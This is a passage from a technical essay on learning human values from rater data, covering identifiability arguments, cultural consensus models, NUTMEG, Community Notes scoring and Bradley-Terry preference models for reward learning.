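When theories fit the data equally well, scientists often prefer the simpler one. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces an object. They describe three absurd people who all behave exactly like a real person. The first values nothing and follows that person's policy by rote. The second values doing exactly what the policy prescribes, and does it perfectly. The third hates exactly those actions and always picks the worst available action by their own values.

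Suppose the shortest program for E's policy is 1,000 bits long. No combination of planner and reward can be much shorter, because running the combination produces the policy. Each absurd combination adds a few instructions to the policy, so it might be 1,020 bits long. A sensible account of E also has to specify how strong each bias is in each situation. If that account takes 1,500 bits, anyone who prefers the simplest combination will choose an absurd one.

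The weakest part of the argument is the figure of 1,500. Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that the sensible account is longer than the absurd ones, but they don't prove it. They cite the complexity of human biases, the variation in people's judgements of what is rational, and the failure of philosophers and economists to find a simple rule. These are good reasons to think that the sensible account is long, but for the argument to work, it has to be longer than the shortest program for the behaviour. If E really does act on values that biases distort, that program might work through the same values and biases. The absurd accounts, which have to include the program, would then be slightly longer than the sensible one.

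Even so, simplicity would not distinguish E's values from their exact opposite. Reversing both the reward and the planner gives someone who wants the opposite of what E wants and always acts against their own wishes. This person would behave exactly as E does, and the program describing them is only a few symbols longer or shorter, a difference that may depend on the programming language.

This argument is less of a problem for simplicity in physics. One could also move all the complexity from the laws of nature into the starting conditions, but physicists can largely accept this because both versions predict the same observations. A developer who wants an AI system to serve E's values, however, needs the reward itself, and the rival accounts disagree about what the reward is.

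The problem also remains if complexity includes a program's running time as well as its length. The person who values nothing is still about as simple as the policy, and so are the other two if the planner can read the program that computes the reward.

### The assumptions that make inference possible

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that observers need "normative assumptions" about what people are likely to value or what counts as reasonable behaviour. Observation alone can't supply them. People often agree when they judge one another's motives and mistakes, so they must share some of these assumptions.

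Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, tested how much such assumptions help. They simulated 12 kinds of agent searching small grids for rewards. Some were short-sighted, some were overconfident or too cautious, and half also acted with random noise. A neural network had to work out both how the agents planned and what they were looking for. The team then measured how much reward someone would collect by acting on the network's conclusions.

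The researchers first assumed that an agent plans in the same way in similar situations. This assumption is not enough by itself, because an agent that always seeks a reward looks the same as one that always avoids the opposite reward. When the network started without a model of how agents plan, acting on the rewards it inferred yielded 2.6% of the possible reward on average. The figure was 86.4% when the network started with a model of agents that plan well and then adjusted it, and 89.5% when it was trained on some tasks with known rewards. Assuming that the agents were perfectly rational, without any adjustment, yielded 67.0%. These were simulations in which the researchers knew the right answers, and they do not show which assumption is true of people.

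In alignment data, answers whose quality nobody disputes can serve as the known rewards. Answers 1 to 4 are of this kind, and E ranks them correctly. If E turns opinions into scores in the same way on every topic, E's scores for answers 5 and 6 are sincere and competent too. This is probably the best argument that E is a dissenter, but the equivalence left open whether E does score the same way on every topic. Shah and colleagues call their version of this assumption strong, since people probably have different biases in different kinds of task.

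A bias need not make values harder to infer if the observer knows about it. In an example from *Human irrationality* (2021), a rational person moves away from a nearby hole whichever reward is larger, so the move reveals nothing about that person's values. An overoptimistic person risks falling in and heads for the larger reward, so an observer who knows about the bias can infer which reward that person values more.

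Each assumption that separates the explanations can fail in ordinary rating work:

| Assumption | What it makes possible | A realistic case in which it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Raters differ along a few shared dimensions, or on types of content known in advance | Separating pattern from noise with one score per rater and output | A careful rater applies a standard that nobody else holds and the analyst did not foresee |
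| A rater judges afresh each time | Separating pattern from noise with repeated ratings | A rater recognises the answer and copies the earlier score |
| Raters make mistakes independently once the true label is known | Measuring the competence of three raters without an answer key | AI raters with similar training all see the same false contradiction |
| Most raters beat chance | Choosing between an answer key and its reverse | Most of the panel misses a coded insult that only the targeted group recognises |
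| Errors depend on an output only through its true label | Giving each rater one set of error rates | A rater judges everyday questions well and medical ones badly |
| Error never makes a rater worse than chance | Treating a consistent reversal as a different truth | A careful rater believes that antibiotics cure colds |
| A rater turns opinions into scores in the same way on every topic | Using undisputed answers to interpret scores on disputed ones | A rater scores writing quality honestly but plays safe on political topics |
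| Raters aim to report what they value | Ruling out values that are the reverse of the ratings | A dissenter guesses the majority's answer so that the client won't reject the work |

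## Can a model allow several right answers and still find careless raters?

Dawid and Skene's model counted raters P and Q as wrong about half the time because it allows only one answer key. A model that allows several keys can count both sides of the dispute over dangerous plans as right. It can still find careless raters, as long as people who share a standard agree with one another and careless raters agree with nobody.

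### Checking for a single answer key

Many of these models grew out of cultural consensus theory. Romney and colleagues estimated each rater's competence from how often pairs of raters match, as in the three-rater calculation for V, W and X. In one test, 41 students answered 40 true-or-false questions of general knowledge. Competences estimated from the matches alone correlated at 0.93 with those based on the correct answers. The inferred answer key was wrong on only one question, about the star of the film *Spartacus*, which most students got wrong. Four of the students were enough to recover 37 of the 40 answers.

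The method assumes that everyone shares one answer key, and analysts can detect when they don't by computing eigenvalues from the table of match rates between pairs of raters. Under a single key, one list of competences accounts for the whole table, after a correction for guessing. The first eigenvalue measures how much of the agreement one list of rater weights can explain, the second measures how much another list can add, and so on. If there is one key, the first eigenvalue should be several times the second, and the first list should have no negative weights. The students' first three eigenvalues were 13.95, 2.71 and 2.28.

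People in a Guatemalan town sorted 27 diseases by whether they were contagious, and again by whether they needed hot or cold remedies. For contagion, the first factor explained 69% of the variance and the second 8%. For remedies, they explained 23% and 20%, and 11 of the 23 raters had negative weights. Romney and colleagues analysed the other 12 separately, in case they had a culture of their own, but the two factors explained 24% and 22%. They concluded that the group had no coherent shared beliefs about hot and cold remedies. A failed check therefore shows that a single answer key doesn't fit the data, but there may be several keys or none.

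### Two camps, or one camp and many careless raters

Anders and Batchelder published a version with several keys for true-or-false data in 2012. Anders and Batchelder (2015), in *Cultural Consensus Theory for the Ordinal Data Case*, extended the approach to ordered scores, and Anders, Oravecz and Batchelder (2014), in *Cultural consensus theory for continuous responses*, to scores on a continuous scale. Each rater belongs to one group, and each group has its own consensus truth. In the continuous model, the correlation between two raters' scores is

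$$r_{ij} = k_i \times k_j \times t_{ij}$$

Here *k*<sub>i</sub> is rater *i*'s correlation with the key of their own group, and *t*<sub>ij</sub> is the correlation between the two raters' keys, which is 1 if both raters are in the same group.

Suppose six raters judge many answers, and each careful rater's judgments correlate at 0.9 with their key. In the first table, raters 1 to 3 form one camp and raters 4 to 6 form another. The two camps' keys correlate at 0, as the keys of L and P did.

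| Two camps | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **1** | 1 | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **2** | 0.81 | 1 | 0.81 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **3** | 0.81 | 0.81 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **4** | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.81 | 0.81 |
| **5** | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.81 | 1 | 0.81 |
| **6** | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.81 | 0.81 | 1 |

In the next table, raters 4 to 6 answer at random.

| One camp, three careless raters | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
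|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **1** | 1 | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **2** | 0.81 | 1 | 0.81 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **3** | 0.81 | 0.81 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **4** | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| **5** | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| **6** | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The correlations involving raters 1 to 3 don't change between these situations, since these raters are uncorrelated with raters 4 to 6 in both. The situations differ only in the correlations among raters 4 to 6, in the bottom right corner of the matrix. The first eigenvalue is 2.62 in both situations. The second is also 2.62 with two camps but 1 with one camp, because a rater uncorrelated with everyone else contributes an eigenvalue of 1.

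The contrast shrinks when the camps agree on most answers. If they disagree on one answer in five, their keys correlate at about 0.6 and the second eigenvalue falls to 1.16, hardly more than a careless rater produces. Anders and colleagues warn that a group may not show up in the eigenvalues if its key resembles another group's or if it has few members.

### Groups, competence and use of the scale

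The continuous model also allows for raters who use the scale differently. After converting scores to log-odds, it describes rater *j*'s score for output *n* as

$$x_{nj} = a_j\,(T_{n,g(j)} + \varepsilon_{nj}) + b_j$$

*T* is the consensus truth for that output in the rater's group, *g*(*j*). The error *ε* varies more for less competent raters and for outputs that are hard to judge. The number *b*<sub>j</sub> shifts all of a rater's scores up or down, and *a*<sub>j</sub> stretches or squeezes them.

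The raters in the first example would each look different in this model. B's severity would appear as a low *b* and C's random scores as large errors, while E's dissent would put E in another group if other raters agreed with E. D gave everything a 4, so D's *a* would be close to 0. D would then appear to use a very narrow part of the scale, and an analyst who looked only at competence might miss that D was careless.

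Anders and colleagues tested the model on simulated scores from three groups of 20 raters. With 30 items, it put every rater in the right group, and its estimates of competence correlated at 0.92 with the true values. They report that it can find groups as small as six raters when there are 30 items, or as small as 25 raters when there are nine items.

They also asked 66 people how important 30 habits were for good health, and settled on three groups, of 39, 14 and 13 people. The two smaller groups thought it much more important than the largest group did to avoid genetically modified food and to "detoxify" the body, but they disagreed about animal products, which one favoured and the other opposed. These are partly questions of fact, so a group's separate answer key may reflect a shared mistake as easily as a shared value.

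The researchers chose the number of groups partly by judgement. They compared the eigenvalues in the real data with those in data simulated from each fitted model, and preferred three groups to two partly because of a third factor that they describe as very small.

### Letting the model choose the number of groups

*Harnessing Collective Intelligence Under a Lack of Cultural Consensus* (Gürkan and Suchow, 2023) presents a version that also estimates the number of groups. It replaces each group's list of answers with a formula based on embeddings, the lists of numbers that neural networks use to represent words or images. This lets it predict what a group would think of an item nobody has rated.

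They applied it to 40 datasets of judgements about jokes, faces, risks, leaders and food. Allowing several groups raised the average share of variance explained from 33% to 41%, and several groups fit every dataset better than one did. For judgements of hair colour, the model found five groups. People are unlikely to hold five different sets of values about hair colour, so some of the groups probably reflect something else.

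A further experiment by Gürkan and Suchow shows how much the number of groups depends on the rest of the model. They held one feature constant at a time, using 210 people's ratings of how effective 293 individuals were as leaders.

| Feature held constant | Groups found | Variance explained |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6 | 35% |
| Shift (*b*) | 2 | 25% |
| Stretch (*a*) | 1 | 31% |
| Competence | 10 | 23% |
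| Item difficulty | 8 | 24% |

When the model assumed all raters were equally competent, it produced ten groups instead of six, probably because the extra groups accounted for unreliable ratings. The single group in the third row is harder to explain, but it at least means that a team should not treat the number of groups as a count of the points of view in its data.

*Modeling Preferences* (Pearce and Erosheva, 2023) also estimates the number of groups, using scores and rankings together. In its mixture model, each group has its own quality for every item and a number for how closely its members' rankings follow those qualities. The model does not estimate competence or severity for individual raters.

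Among 5,000 Japanese adults who ranked ten kinds of sushi, the model found eight groups. If two kinds differ in quality by 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1, members of the group that agrees most rank the better one higher 82% of the time. In the group that agrees least, which put egg, shrimp and cucumber roll at the top, the figure is 57%. Members of that group, about 5% of the sample, may share an unusual taste, or the model may have grouped together people who ranked carelessly.

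### AI models compared with national cultures

In *Carefully Considering Culture* (August 2026), Pothugunta and Lalor applied cultural consensus theory to ten language models, none newer than 2025. They prompted each model to answer an international values survey for each of ten countries, using six versions of the prompt. This gave 60 sets of answers per country. They compared these with real respondents' answers in 12 subject areas.

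In the five countries with little ethnic diversity, the answer key inferred from the models matched the one inferred from people on 88% of the questions about corruption. But the models agreed with one another more than people did, with the first factor explaining 12 percentage points more of the variance in their answers. Pothugunta and Lalor call this "consensus inflation". On science and technology, the models again agreed with one another more than people did, but the two keys matched only 48% of the time. On happiness, the keys matched 36% of the time, and the models agreed with one another much less than people did.

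The extra agreement may come partly from the design, because each model supplied six of the 60 sets of answers, so the sets were not independent. The study also fits a single key to each country, including the five it classes as multicultural. Its formula for competence takes the absolute value of each rater's weight, so someone who consistently opposed the majority would look as competent as someone who agreed with it. Romney and colleagues treated negative weights as a sign that their model did not apply. Pothugunta and Lalor caution that high competence here means being close to the majority's answers, not knowing the culture better.

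### NUTMEG: one key for each known group

The models above infer the groups from the ratings. In Ivey's NUTMEG, the analyst supplies them, usually from demographic information. The model is MACE with a separate key for each group, and it assumes that labels arise in three steps:

1. Each output gets a true label for each group, with every label equally likely.
2. Each time a rater labels an output, the rater's competence is the probability of an honest attempt. Otherwise the rater "spams", as in MACE.
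3. A rater who makes an honest attempt gives the true label of their own group.

If the analyst puts L, M and N in one group and P and Q in another, the model can give the groups different keys for answers 5 to 8 and treat all five raters as fully competent.

Ivey tested NUTMEG on simulated data with 150 raters, 80% in a majority group and 20% in a minority. Five raters labelled each of 500 items, choosing between two labels. The paper says that each rater labelled more than 20 items, but it also reports an average of 16.67, which matches 500 × 5 / 150. Ivey varied the share of items on which the groups disagreed from none to all, and the average rate of spam from 0 to 25%.

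NUTMEG's competence estimates had an average correlation of 0.81 with the true values, compared with 0.58 for MACE. As the groups disagreed more, MACE and four other methods that use a single answer key got more of the minority's labels wrong, while NUTMEG recovered most of them. Raising the spam rate from 0 to 25% reduced NUTMEG's accuracy on the minority's labels by an average of 4.22%.

The minority's labels were harder to recover because there were so few. With five raters drawn at random, about a third of items have no minority rater and another two fifths have only one. If that one rater spams, there is no other label from the group on that item to compare with. NUTMEG also overestimated disagreement between the groups when they rarely disagreed. According to Ivey, a single odd label can raise the estimate, and spam makes this worse.

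Another simulation varied the size of the minority, with 10% spam and disagreement on 20% of items. When the minority made up 30% of raters, five labels per item were enough for 92% accuracy on its labels, compared with 80% from copying the majority's labels. When it made up 10%, even 15 labels per item were not enough. Both cases provide about 1.5 minority labels per item, so a team that wants to represent a small group should recruit more of its members instead of more raters in general.

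These simulations follow NUTMEG's own assumptions, so real data are a harder test. Ivey's team used POPQUORN, a dataset in which people rated texts for politeness and offensiveness, and grouped raters by gender, age, race or education. For each task, they trained language models on labels from NUTMEG, MACE, majority voting and individual raters. They then compared the models' predictions with labels from new raters in each group.

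On politeness, the models trained on NUTMEG's labels came closest to the new raters' answers. On offensiveness, the methods did not differ significantly. Ivey interprets this to mean that views on offensiveness do not vary systematically between these groups, since people disagreed, for example, about encouraging remarks that contained swear words. The test counts every new rater's labels as correct, including any careless ones, so even the politeness result does not show that the labels NUTMEG discounted were careless.

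### Leniency and viewpoint in Community Notes

A similar idea is in use on the social network X, formerly Twitter. Users write notes that add context to misleading posts, other users rate the notes, and a model decides which ones the public sees. X calls the system Community Notes. Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues (2022), in *Birdwatch*, describe its original model, which predicts user *u*'s rating of note *n*, from 0 (not helpful) to 1 (helpful), as

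$$\hat{r}_{un} = \mu + i_u + i_n + f_u f_n$$

The constant *μ* reflects how readily users in general call notes helpful, and *i*<sub>u</sub> is the user's leniency. The factor *f*<sub>u</sub> is the user's viewpoint and *f*<sub>n</sub> is the note's slant. Their product raises the prediction when their signs match and lowers it when their signs differ. The term *i*<sub>n</sub> is the note's helpfulness after allowing for leniency and viewpoint, and the public saw a note if this was at least 0.40. The model learns viewpoints from the ratings, without data on anyone's politics.

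Several combinations of these numbers often fit the ratings almost equally well, so the model uses regularization, a penalty on large values. The penalty is 0.15 times the square of each value for *μ*, *i*<sub>u</sub> and *i*<sub>n</sub>, and 0.03 times the square for the factors. The model therefore explains the ratings by viewpoint as far as possible before it uses leniency or helpfulness.

Suppose the expected rating is 0.5, and everyone who rates a note has a viewpoint of 1 and calls it helpful. The model has to account for the extra 0.5 using the note's slant and helpfulness. Because it penalizes slant less than helpfulness, the best fit gives slant 0.41 and helpfulness only 0.08, so the note stays hidden. With equal penalties, each would get about 0.25. If half the raters instead have a viewpoint of −1 and everyone still calls the note helpful, slant can't explain the result, because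 it would lower the prediction for half of them. Helpfulness then rises to 0.43, and the public sees the note.

The same arithmetic applies to users. If a harsh user has rated only notes with a slant of 1 and rejected them all, the model estimates a viewpoint of −0.41 and a leniency of −0.08. It wrongly attributes most of the harshness to an opposing viewpoint, and only ratings of notes with other slants could correct this. Wojcik and colleagues cite research suggesting that users tend to rate notes from the other side, so this error may be common.

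The equation has no term for competence, so a separate filter deals with careless raters. After a first round, the 2022 system kept only users who matched at least 66% of the provisional labels, counting only early ratings so that people could not copy the result. Together with checks on the notes that users had written, this removed about half of the raters. The filter penalizes dissenters less than most agreement filters do, because notes that divide the two sides usually get no provisional label and so don't count. It can also let careless raters through. Someone who rates by coin toss has a 50% chance of passing if only three ratings count, and a 17% chance if ten do.

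In a survey of Twitter users, people who saw notes chosen by the model were 41% less likely to agree with the misleading post than people who saw no note. For notes that at least 84% of raters had called helpful, the figure was 22%. Twitter used this survey to choose the model, which biases the comparison in that model's favor. In a later survey, which also included notes below the public threshold, people who saw notes were 26% less likely to agree.

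Community Notes is designed to find what both sides accept, so it doesn't provide a separate answer key for each side. If raters with one viewpoint chose answer 5 and raters with the other chose answer 6, neither answer would reach the threshold.

### A dissenter with no allies

Rater E is harder to represent when nobody else on the panel shares E's standard. A model with several keys can put E in the main group with large errors, or in a group of one whose key fits E's scores perfectly. A faster version of Gürkan and Suchow's model always creates a group of one when a rater's competence is too low in every existing group, and uses that rater's answers as the key. But this would also put C, who rates at random, in a group of one, where C would look perfectly competent.

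Pearce and Erosheva modeled a real panel of 17 reviewers who judged 25 grant proposals. The model put 16 reviewers in one group and one in another. The lone reviewer's scores and rankings also contradicted each other badly, which suggests carelessness more than principled disagreement. But another reviewer was just as inconsistent and stayed in the main group. Pearce and Erosheva advise the funder to consider why the lone reviewer's preferences were so unusual before deciding whether to count them.

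In NUTMEG, a rater can be the only member of a demographic group. Suppose such a rater labels 14 of 20 outputs safe. If the rater always follows their own answer key, in which both labels are equally likely, the probability of these 20 labels is 0.5<sup>20</sup>, or about one in a million. If the rater ignores the content and says "safe" 70% of the time, the probability is about five in a million. Leaving aside its priors, NUTMEG will therefore lean towards treating the labels as spam, even if the rater worked carefully. If the labels were split evenly, both explanations would fit them equally well.

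### A dissenter within a demographic group

If P and L are both women in their thirties, and the analyst groups raters by age and gender, NUTMEG gives them the same key. Assuming a rater chooses evenly between two labels when spamming, one who departs from the group's key on a share *d* of outputs gets a competence of 1 − 2*d*. Dissent on a fifth of outputs reduces competence to 0.6, and dissent on half reduces it to 0. NUTMEG prevents the rest of the panel from outvoting a group, but it still lowers the competence of a dissenter inside the group, as MACE does.

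Grouping raters by their answers avoids this problem. In the leadership data, Gürkan and Suchow found that demographic features gave little insight into the groups their model inferred. Ivey suggested that NUTMEG could also use inferred groups, but did not test this. Even then, each rater would belong to a single group. Someone who sides with P on dangerous plans and with L on politics would fit neither key well, and would look less competent than someone who follows one camp on everything.

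Community Notes places raters along a line instead of in groups, but in 2022 it used only one line. If a rater's standard is unrelated to that line, the model treats their ratings as noise, and they may fail the 66% filter by rejecting notes that people on both sides like.

### Careless raters who agree with each other

Careless raters can agree with one another, for example if they copy from a shared file or paste every question into the same chatbot. If raters 4 to 6 in the tables above all submitted the same list of random labels, their correlations with each other would be 1 and their eigenvalue would be 3, higher than the careful camp's 2.62. A model with several answer keys would put them in their own group and give them the highest competence scores on the panel. Gürkan and Suchow leave open how well their model would withstand raters who coordinate their answers.

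In NUTMEG, the damage depends on where the copyists are. Honest raters would usually outvote three copyists in a group of 120, and the copyists would get low competence scores. In a group that supplies only one or two labels per item, the copyists could decide the group's answer key. Community Notes offers more protection because its model assigns similar viewpoints to copyists who always rate alike, then attributes a note's popularity with them mostly to slant. To publish a note, they would need accounts with a history of rating on both sides.

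The four clear answers still distinguish P and Q from a pair of copyists. P and Q agree with everyone else about them, while copyists using a random list would have only a 1 in 16 chance of doing so. This difference shows up when the labels are compared answer by answer, but not in the table of correlations, where both pairs correlate at about 0 with L. It would disappear if the copyists rated the clear answers carefully and copied only the difficult ones.

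## What changes when raters choose between two answers instead of scoring them?

Most of the rater models described so far start from scores or labels, but developers usually train reward models on choices between two answers. Choices remove some differences between raters. They also create a new problem, because a careless rater and a rater who sees little difference between the answers can produce the same data.

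### Severity cancels

In the Bradley–Terry model, the log-odds of choosing answer *i* over answer *j* equal the difference in their qualities, *r*<sub>i</sub> − *r*<sub>j</sub>. Suppose a rater has severity *α* and so judges every answer to be worse by that amount. The log-odds become

$$(r_i - \alpha) - (r_j - \alpha) = r_i - r_j$$

A rater's severity, whatever its size, cancels out when they choose between two answers. Rater B scored all six answers one point below rater A, but the two would make the same choice in all 13 pairs to which they gave unequal scores. Choices can also remove differences in how much of the scale people use. *On the Identifiability of Mixtures of Ranking Models* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of one person who rates three films 1, 4 and 7 out of 10 and another who rates them 7, 8 and 9. Both people rank the films in the same order.

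Asking raters to choose between two answers removes differences in severity, which are sometimes worth keeping. In *Crowdsourcing subjective annotations using pairwise comparisons reduces bias and error*, Narimanzadeh, Badie-Modiri and colleagues (2023) model a rater who labels a comment "toxic" if it exceeds a personal threshold. A rater who picks the more toxic of two comments doesn't need a threshold. The two moderators, one of whom flagged comments above a 50% probability of being hateful and the other above 25%, would therefore agree on every comparison. A platform could not use their choices to decide which comments to remove, which is the only thing they disagree about.

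### Habits that don't cancel

Rater D, who gave every answer a 4, now has to choose and may click the first answer each time. This habit doesn't cancel, because it favours one answer in the pair. An analyst can model it by adding a constant *γ* to the log-odds of picking the first answer. If *γ* is 1.1, the rater picks the first of two equally good answers 75% of the time.

Showing the answers in random order stops the habit from favouring any particular answer, but it makes the rater look less consistent. Suppose that without the habit this rater would choose answer *i* over answer *j* 75% of the time. With it, the rater chooses *i* 90% of the time when *i* comes first and 50% when it comes second, which averages to 70%. An analyst who ignores the order will estimate a quality gap of 0.85 instead of 1.1. If the dataset records the order, the analyst can estimate *γ* and correct for it.

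A preference for longer answers is harder to classify, because it is a habit if the rater takes length as a sign of effort but a value if the rater wants the detail. The choices can show how much weight a rater puts on length, but not why.

### Consistency multiplied by values

Careful raters can still differ in the weights they put on different qualities. They can also differ in choice consistency, *β*, which is how reliably they pick the option they value more. With two qualities, the usual model is

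$$P(i \succ j) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\beta\,(w_1 d_1 + w_2 d_2)}}$$

Here *d*<sub>1</sub> and *d*<sub>2</sub> are the amounts by which answer *i* is better than answer *j* on each quality, and *w*<sub>1</sub> and *w*<sub>2</sub> are the rater's weights. Suppose *i* is better by 1 point on one quality and by 0.5 on the other. For a rater with weights of 1 and 1 and a *β* of 2, the log-odds of choosing *i* are 2 × 1.5 = 3. For a rater with weights of 2 and 2 and a *β* of 1, they are 1 × 3 = 3. Both raters choose *i* about 95% of the time, and their probabilities would match on every other pair too, so only the products *βw*<sub>1</sub> and *βw*<sub>2</sub> can be determined from their choices.

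Dividing one product by the other cancels *β* and leaves the ratio of the weights, which shows how the rater trades one quality against the other. In the table, four raters compare two kinds of pair. The answers in a pair differ by one point on a single quality, either respect for the user's freedom or protection of the user's safety.

| Rater | Chooses the answer with more freedom | Chooses the safer answer | *β* × weight on freedom | *β* × weight on safety |
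|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 88% | 73% | 2 | 1 |
| Y | 62% | 56% | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| E | 73% | 88% | 1 | 2 |
| Z | 27% | 12% | −1 | −2 |

A and Y both put twice as much weight on freedom as on safety, and E does the reverse. No change in *β* could turn A's choices into E's, so if the model is right, their weights differ. But a small weight on safety may mean either that a rater cares little about danger or that they often fail to notice it.

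Y's products are a quarter of A's. Y may share A's values and choose carelessly, or may pay full attention and care less about both qualities. The ratio is also harder to learn from someone like Y. After 100 comparisons of each kind, the standard errors of A's products are about 0.3 and 0.2, small enough to show that A cares about both qualities. Y's standard errors are about 0.2, nearly as large as Y's product for safety, so the data barely show which quality Y cares about more.

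Z has the same ratio as E but makes the opposite choices. Z may want what E wants but regularly pick the wrong answer, perhaps after misreading the instructions. Or Z may prefer answers that offer less freedom and less safety. A negative *β* with E's weights gives exactly the same probabilities as a positive *β* of the same size with the signs of those weights reversed. This is a simple case of the problem that Armstrong and Mindermann describe.

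Learning the ratio also requires pairs in which the qualities vary separately. *Learning Mixtures of Random Utility Models with Features from Incomplete Preferences* (Zhao, Liu and Xia, 2020) gives an example of two cars, where the more expensive one is also more fuel-efficient. Buyers' choices fit a model in which a high price puts people off and efficiency attracts them, but they fit equally well with a model in which a high price attracts people and efficiency makes no difference. Similarly, if the longer answer in every pair is also the more accurate one, nobody can tell whether a rater is rewarding length or accuracy.

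Pairs that force a trade-off are especially useful. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback: A Statistical Perspective* gives a formula by which a comparison that a rater would decide 50–50 carries about five times as much information as one the rater would decide 95–5, for quality gaps of the same size. Rater A would be evenly split between an answer that is two points safer and one that offers one point more freedom.

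### Carelessness or indifference?

*β* has no fixed meaning, so researchers often assign it one. *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (2025) interprets a similar number as the rater's commitment, where 1 gives the ordinary Bradley–Terry model and 0 gives random choices. An attentive rater who finds most pairs about equally good would then look uncommitted.

The same paper also describes a different kind of carelessness, in which the rater answers some comparisons at random and the rest properly. Pairs of very unequal quality can distinguish this from a low *β*. If a committed rater would choose the better answer in a pair 90% of the time, a rater who tosses a coin on a fifth of all comparisons would choose it 82% of the time, and so would a rater with a *β* of 0.69. If the quality gap doubles, the coin-tosser chooses the better answer 89% of the time and the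 low-*β* rater 95%. As the gap grows further, the coin-tosser never gets above 90%, while the low-*β* rater approaches 100%.

Unequal pairs don't help identify a rater who skims, because someone who notices only large differences makes the same choices as someone who notices every difference but doesn't mind the small ones.

### The same dispute in economics

Economists who model consumer choice have argued for decades about this product of scale and preference weights. Swait and Louviere (1993), in *The Role of the Scale Parameter*, pointed out that the scale is inversely related to the variance of the random part of people's choices. If the random part has twice the standard deviation in one group, that group's estimated weights will be half as large, even if both groups want the same things.

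Some researchers then argued that many apparent differences in taste are really differences in consistency. Fiebig and colleagues (2010), in *The Generalized Multinomial Logit Model*, built a model with a separate term for each and compared it with simpler models on ten datasets. Hess and Rose (2012), in *Can scale and coefficient heterogeneity be separated in random coefficients models?*, called attempts to separate the two "misguided". They argued that the data identify only the product of the two, so splitting it into two random terms is another way of writing the same model. If the split version fits better, that is because it allows a more flexible distribution of weights.

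If people differ only in consistency, all their weights rise and fall together. But weights can also be correlated because tastes are related. Hess and Train (2017), in *Correlation and Scale in Mixed Logit Models*, consider people choosing household appliances. Those who respond strongly to rebates may also respond strongly to cheap loans, which makes the two weights positively correlated. People who dislike borrowing may prefer rebates, which lowers the correlation, while differences in consistency raise it. If the estimated correlation is 0.3, the choices don't show how much each cause contributed. The Fiebig model has a single number for correlation, which combines all three effects.

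Similarly, raters with large weights on both accuracy and clarity may choose more consistently than others, or they may care more about both qualities.

Hess and Rose's objection does not apply to the ratios of the weights. They quote earlier researchers, who point out that these ratios must vary between people if the weights are less than perfectly correlated. Comparisons can therefore show that raters value different things, but not how much of the variation in the size of the weights is due to carelessness. Hess and Rose also exempt models that tie consistency to something measured separately, such as facts about the person or the choice situation.

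### A 60/40 split

Estimating a rater's ratio takes many comparisons by that rater. Suppose instead that each of 100 raters chooses once between an answer that helps with the solo climb and one that refuses, and 60 choose the helpful answer. From these choices we can estimate only the average of the raters' individual probabilities, which *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) calls the pooled win probability. As with the earlier 70–30 split, every rater may be unsure, or the raters may form two committed camps. Bradley–Terry gives a quality gap of 0.41 in both cases.

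Adding a third answer can expose the camps, even if each rater still makes only one choice. Suppose the third answer is a compromise that gives general safety advice but no plan for the climb. A's camp, 60% of raters, prefers help to the compromise and the compromise to the refusal, while E's camp has the reverse order. In every pair, 60% then choose the more helpful answer. Under a single Bradley–Terry model, the quality gaps between help and the compromise and between the compromise and the refusal add up to 0.81, so help should beat the refusal 69% of the time. It wins only 60% of the time, so one shared set of qualities cannot explain the data.

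Zhang, Zhang and colleagues studied raters who fall into two camps, each following its own Bradley–Terry model. They proved that with at least five answers, the choice probabilities almost always determine the quality each camp assigns to each answer and the size of each camp, even if nobody knows which choices came from the same person. The exceptions make up a vanishingly small share of the possible values.

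Counting the unknowns helps explain why at least five answers are needed. Two camps of raters judging *n* answers have 2(*n* − 1) quality gaps, plus one number for the camps' relative size. Four answers give seven unknowns but only six pairs to estimate them from, while five answers give nine unknowns and ten pairs. Having enough pairs doesn't guarantee a unique solution, so the proof also needed algebraic geometry and computer algebra.

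The result assumes that analysts know the choice probabilities exactly and that raters compare every pair of answers. A request with only two answers provides just one probability, so the 60/40 split remains ambiguous unless a model connects requests through features of the answers. Zhao and colleagues proved a similar result for two-camp models that use such features, but their proof applies to rankings that start with each person's favourites and requires an extra condition on the features.

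The camps are much easier to see when each rater makes two choices. Suppose everyone chooses between the helpful answer and the compromise, then between the compromise and the refusal. If all raters are unsure and have an independent 60% chance of picking the more helpful answer each time, 36% will pick it both times, 16% neither time, and 48% once. If the raters form two committed camps, 60% will pick it both times, 40% neither time, and none once.

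As with separate answer keys, a clear split between groups of raters may come from a shared mistake instead of a shared value. Within each group, consistency and values are still multiplied together.

### Hidden context and the Borda count

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, use the term "hidden context" for anything that affects raters' choices but is missing from the reward model's inputs. This includes the rater's identity, if the model doesn't receive it, as well as random slips, differences in instructions and differences in values.

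Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that Bradley–Terry training ranks answers by their Borda count, a voting rule. An answer's Borda count is the average probability that raters prefer it to each of the other answers. The theorem assumes unlimited data in which every pair appears equally often.

The Borda count can overrule a majority. Suppose raters compare help with two refusals, one reasoned and one a single curt line. A's camp, again 60%, ranks help first, the reasoned refusal second and the curt one last. E's camp, the other 40%, ranks the reasoned refusal first, the curt one second and help last. The reasoned refusal gets the highest Borda score, even though 60% of raters rank help first.

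| Answer | Preferred to help | Preferred to reasoned refusal | Preferred to curt refusal | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Help | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Reasoned refusal | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
| Curt refusal | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

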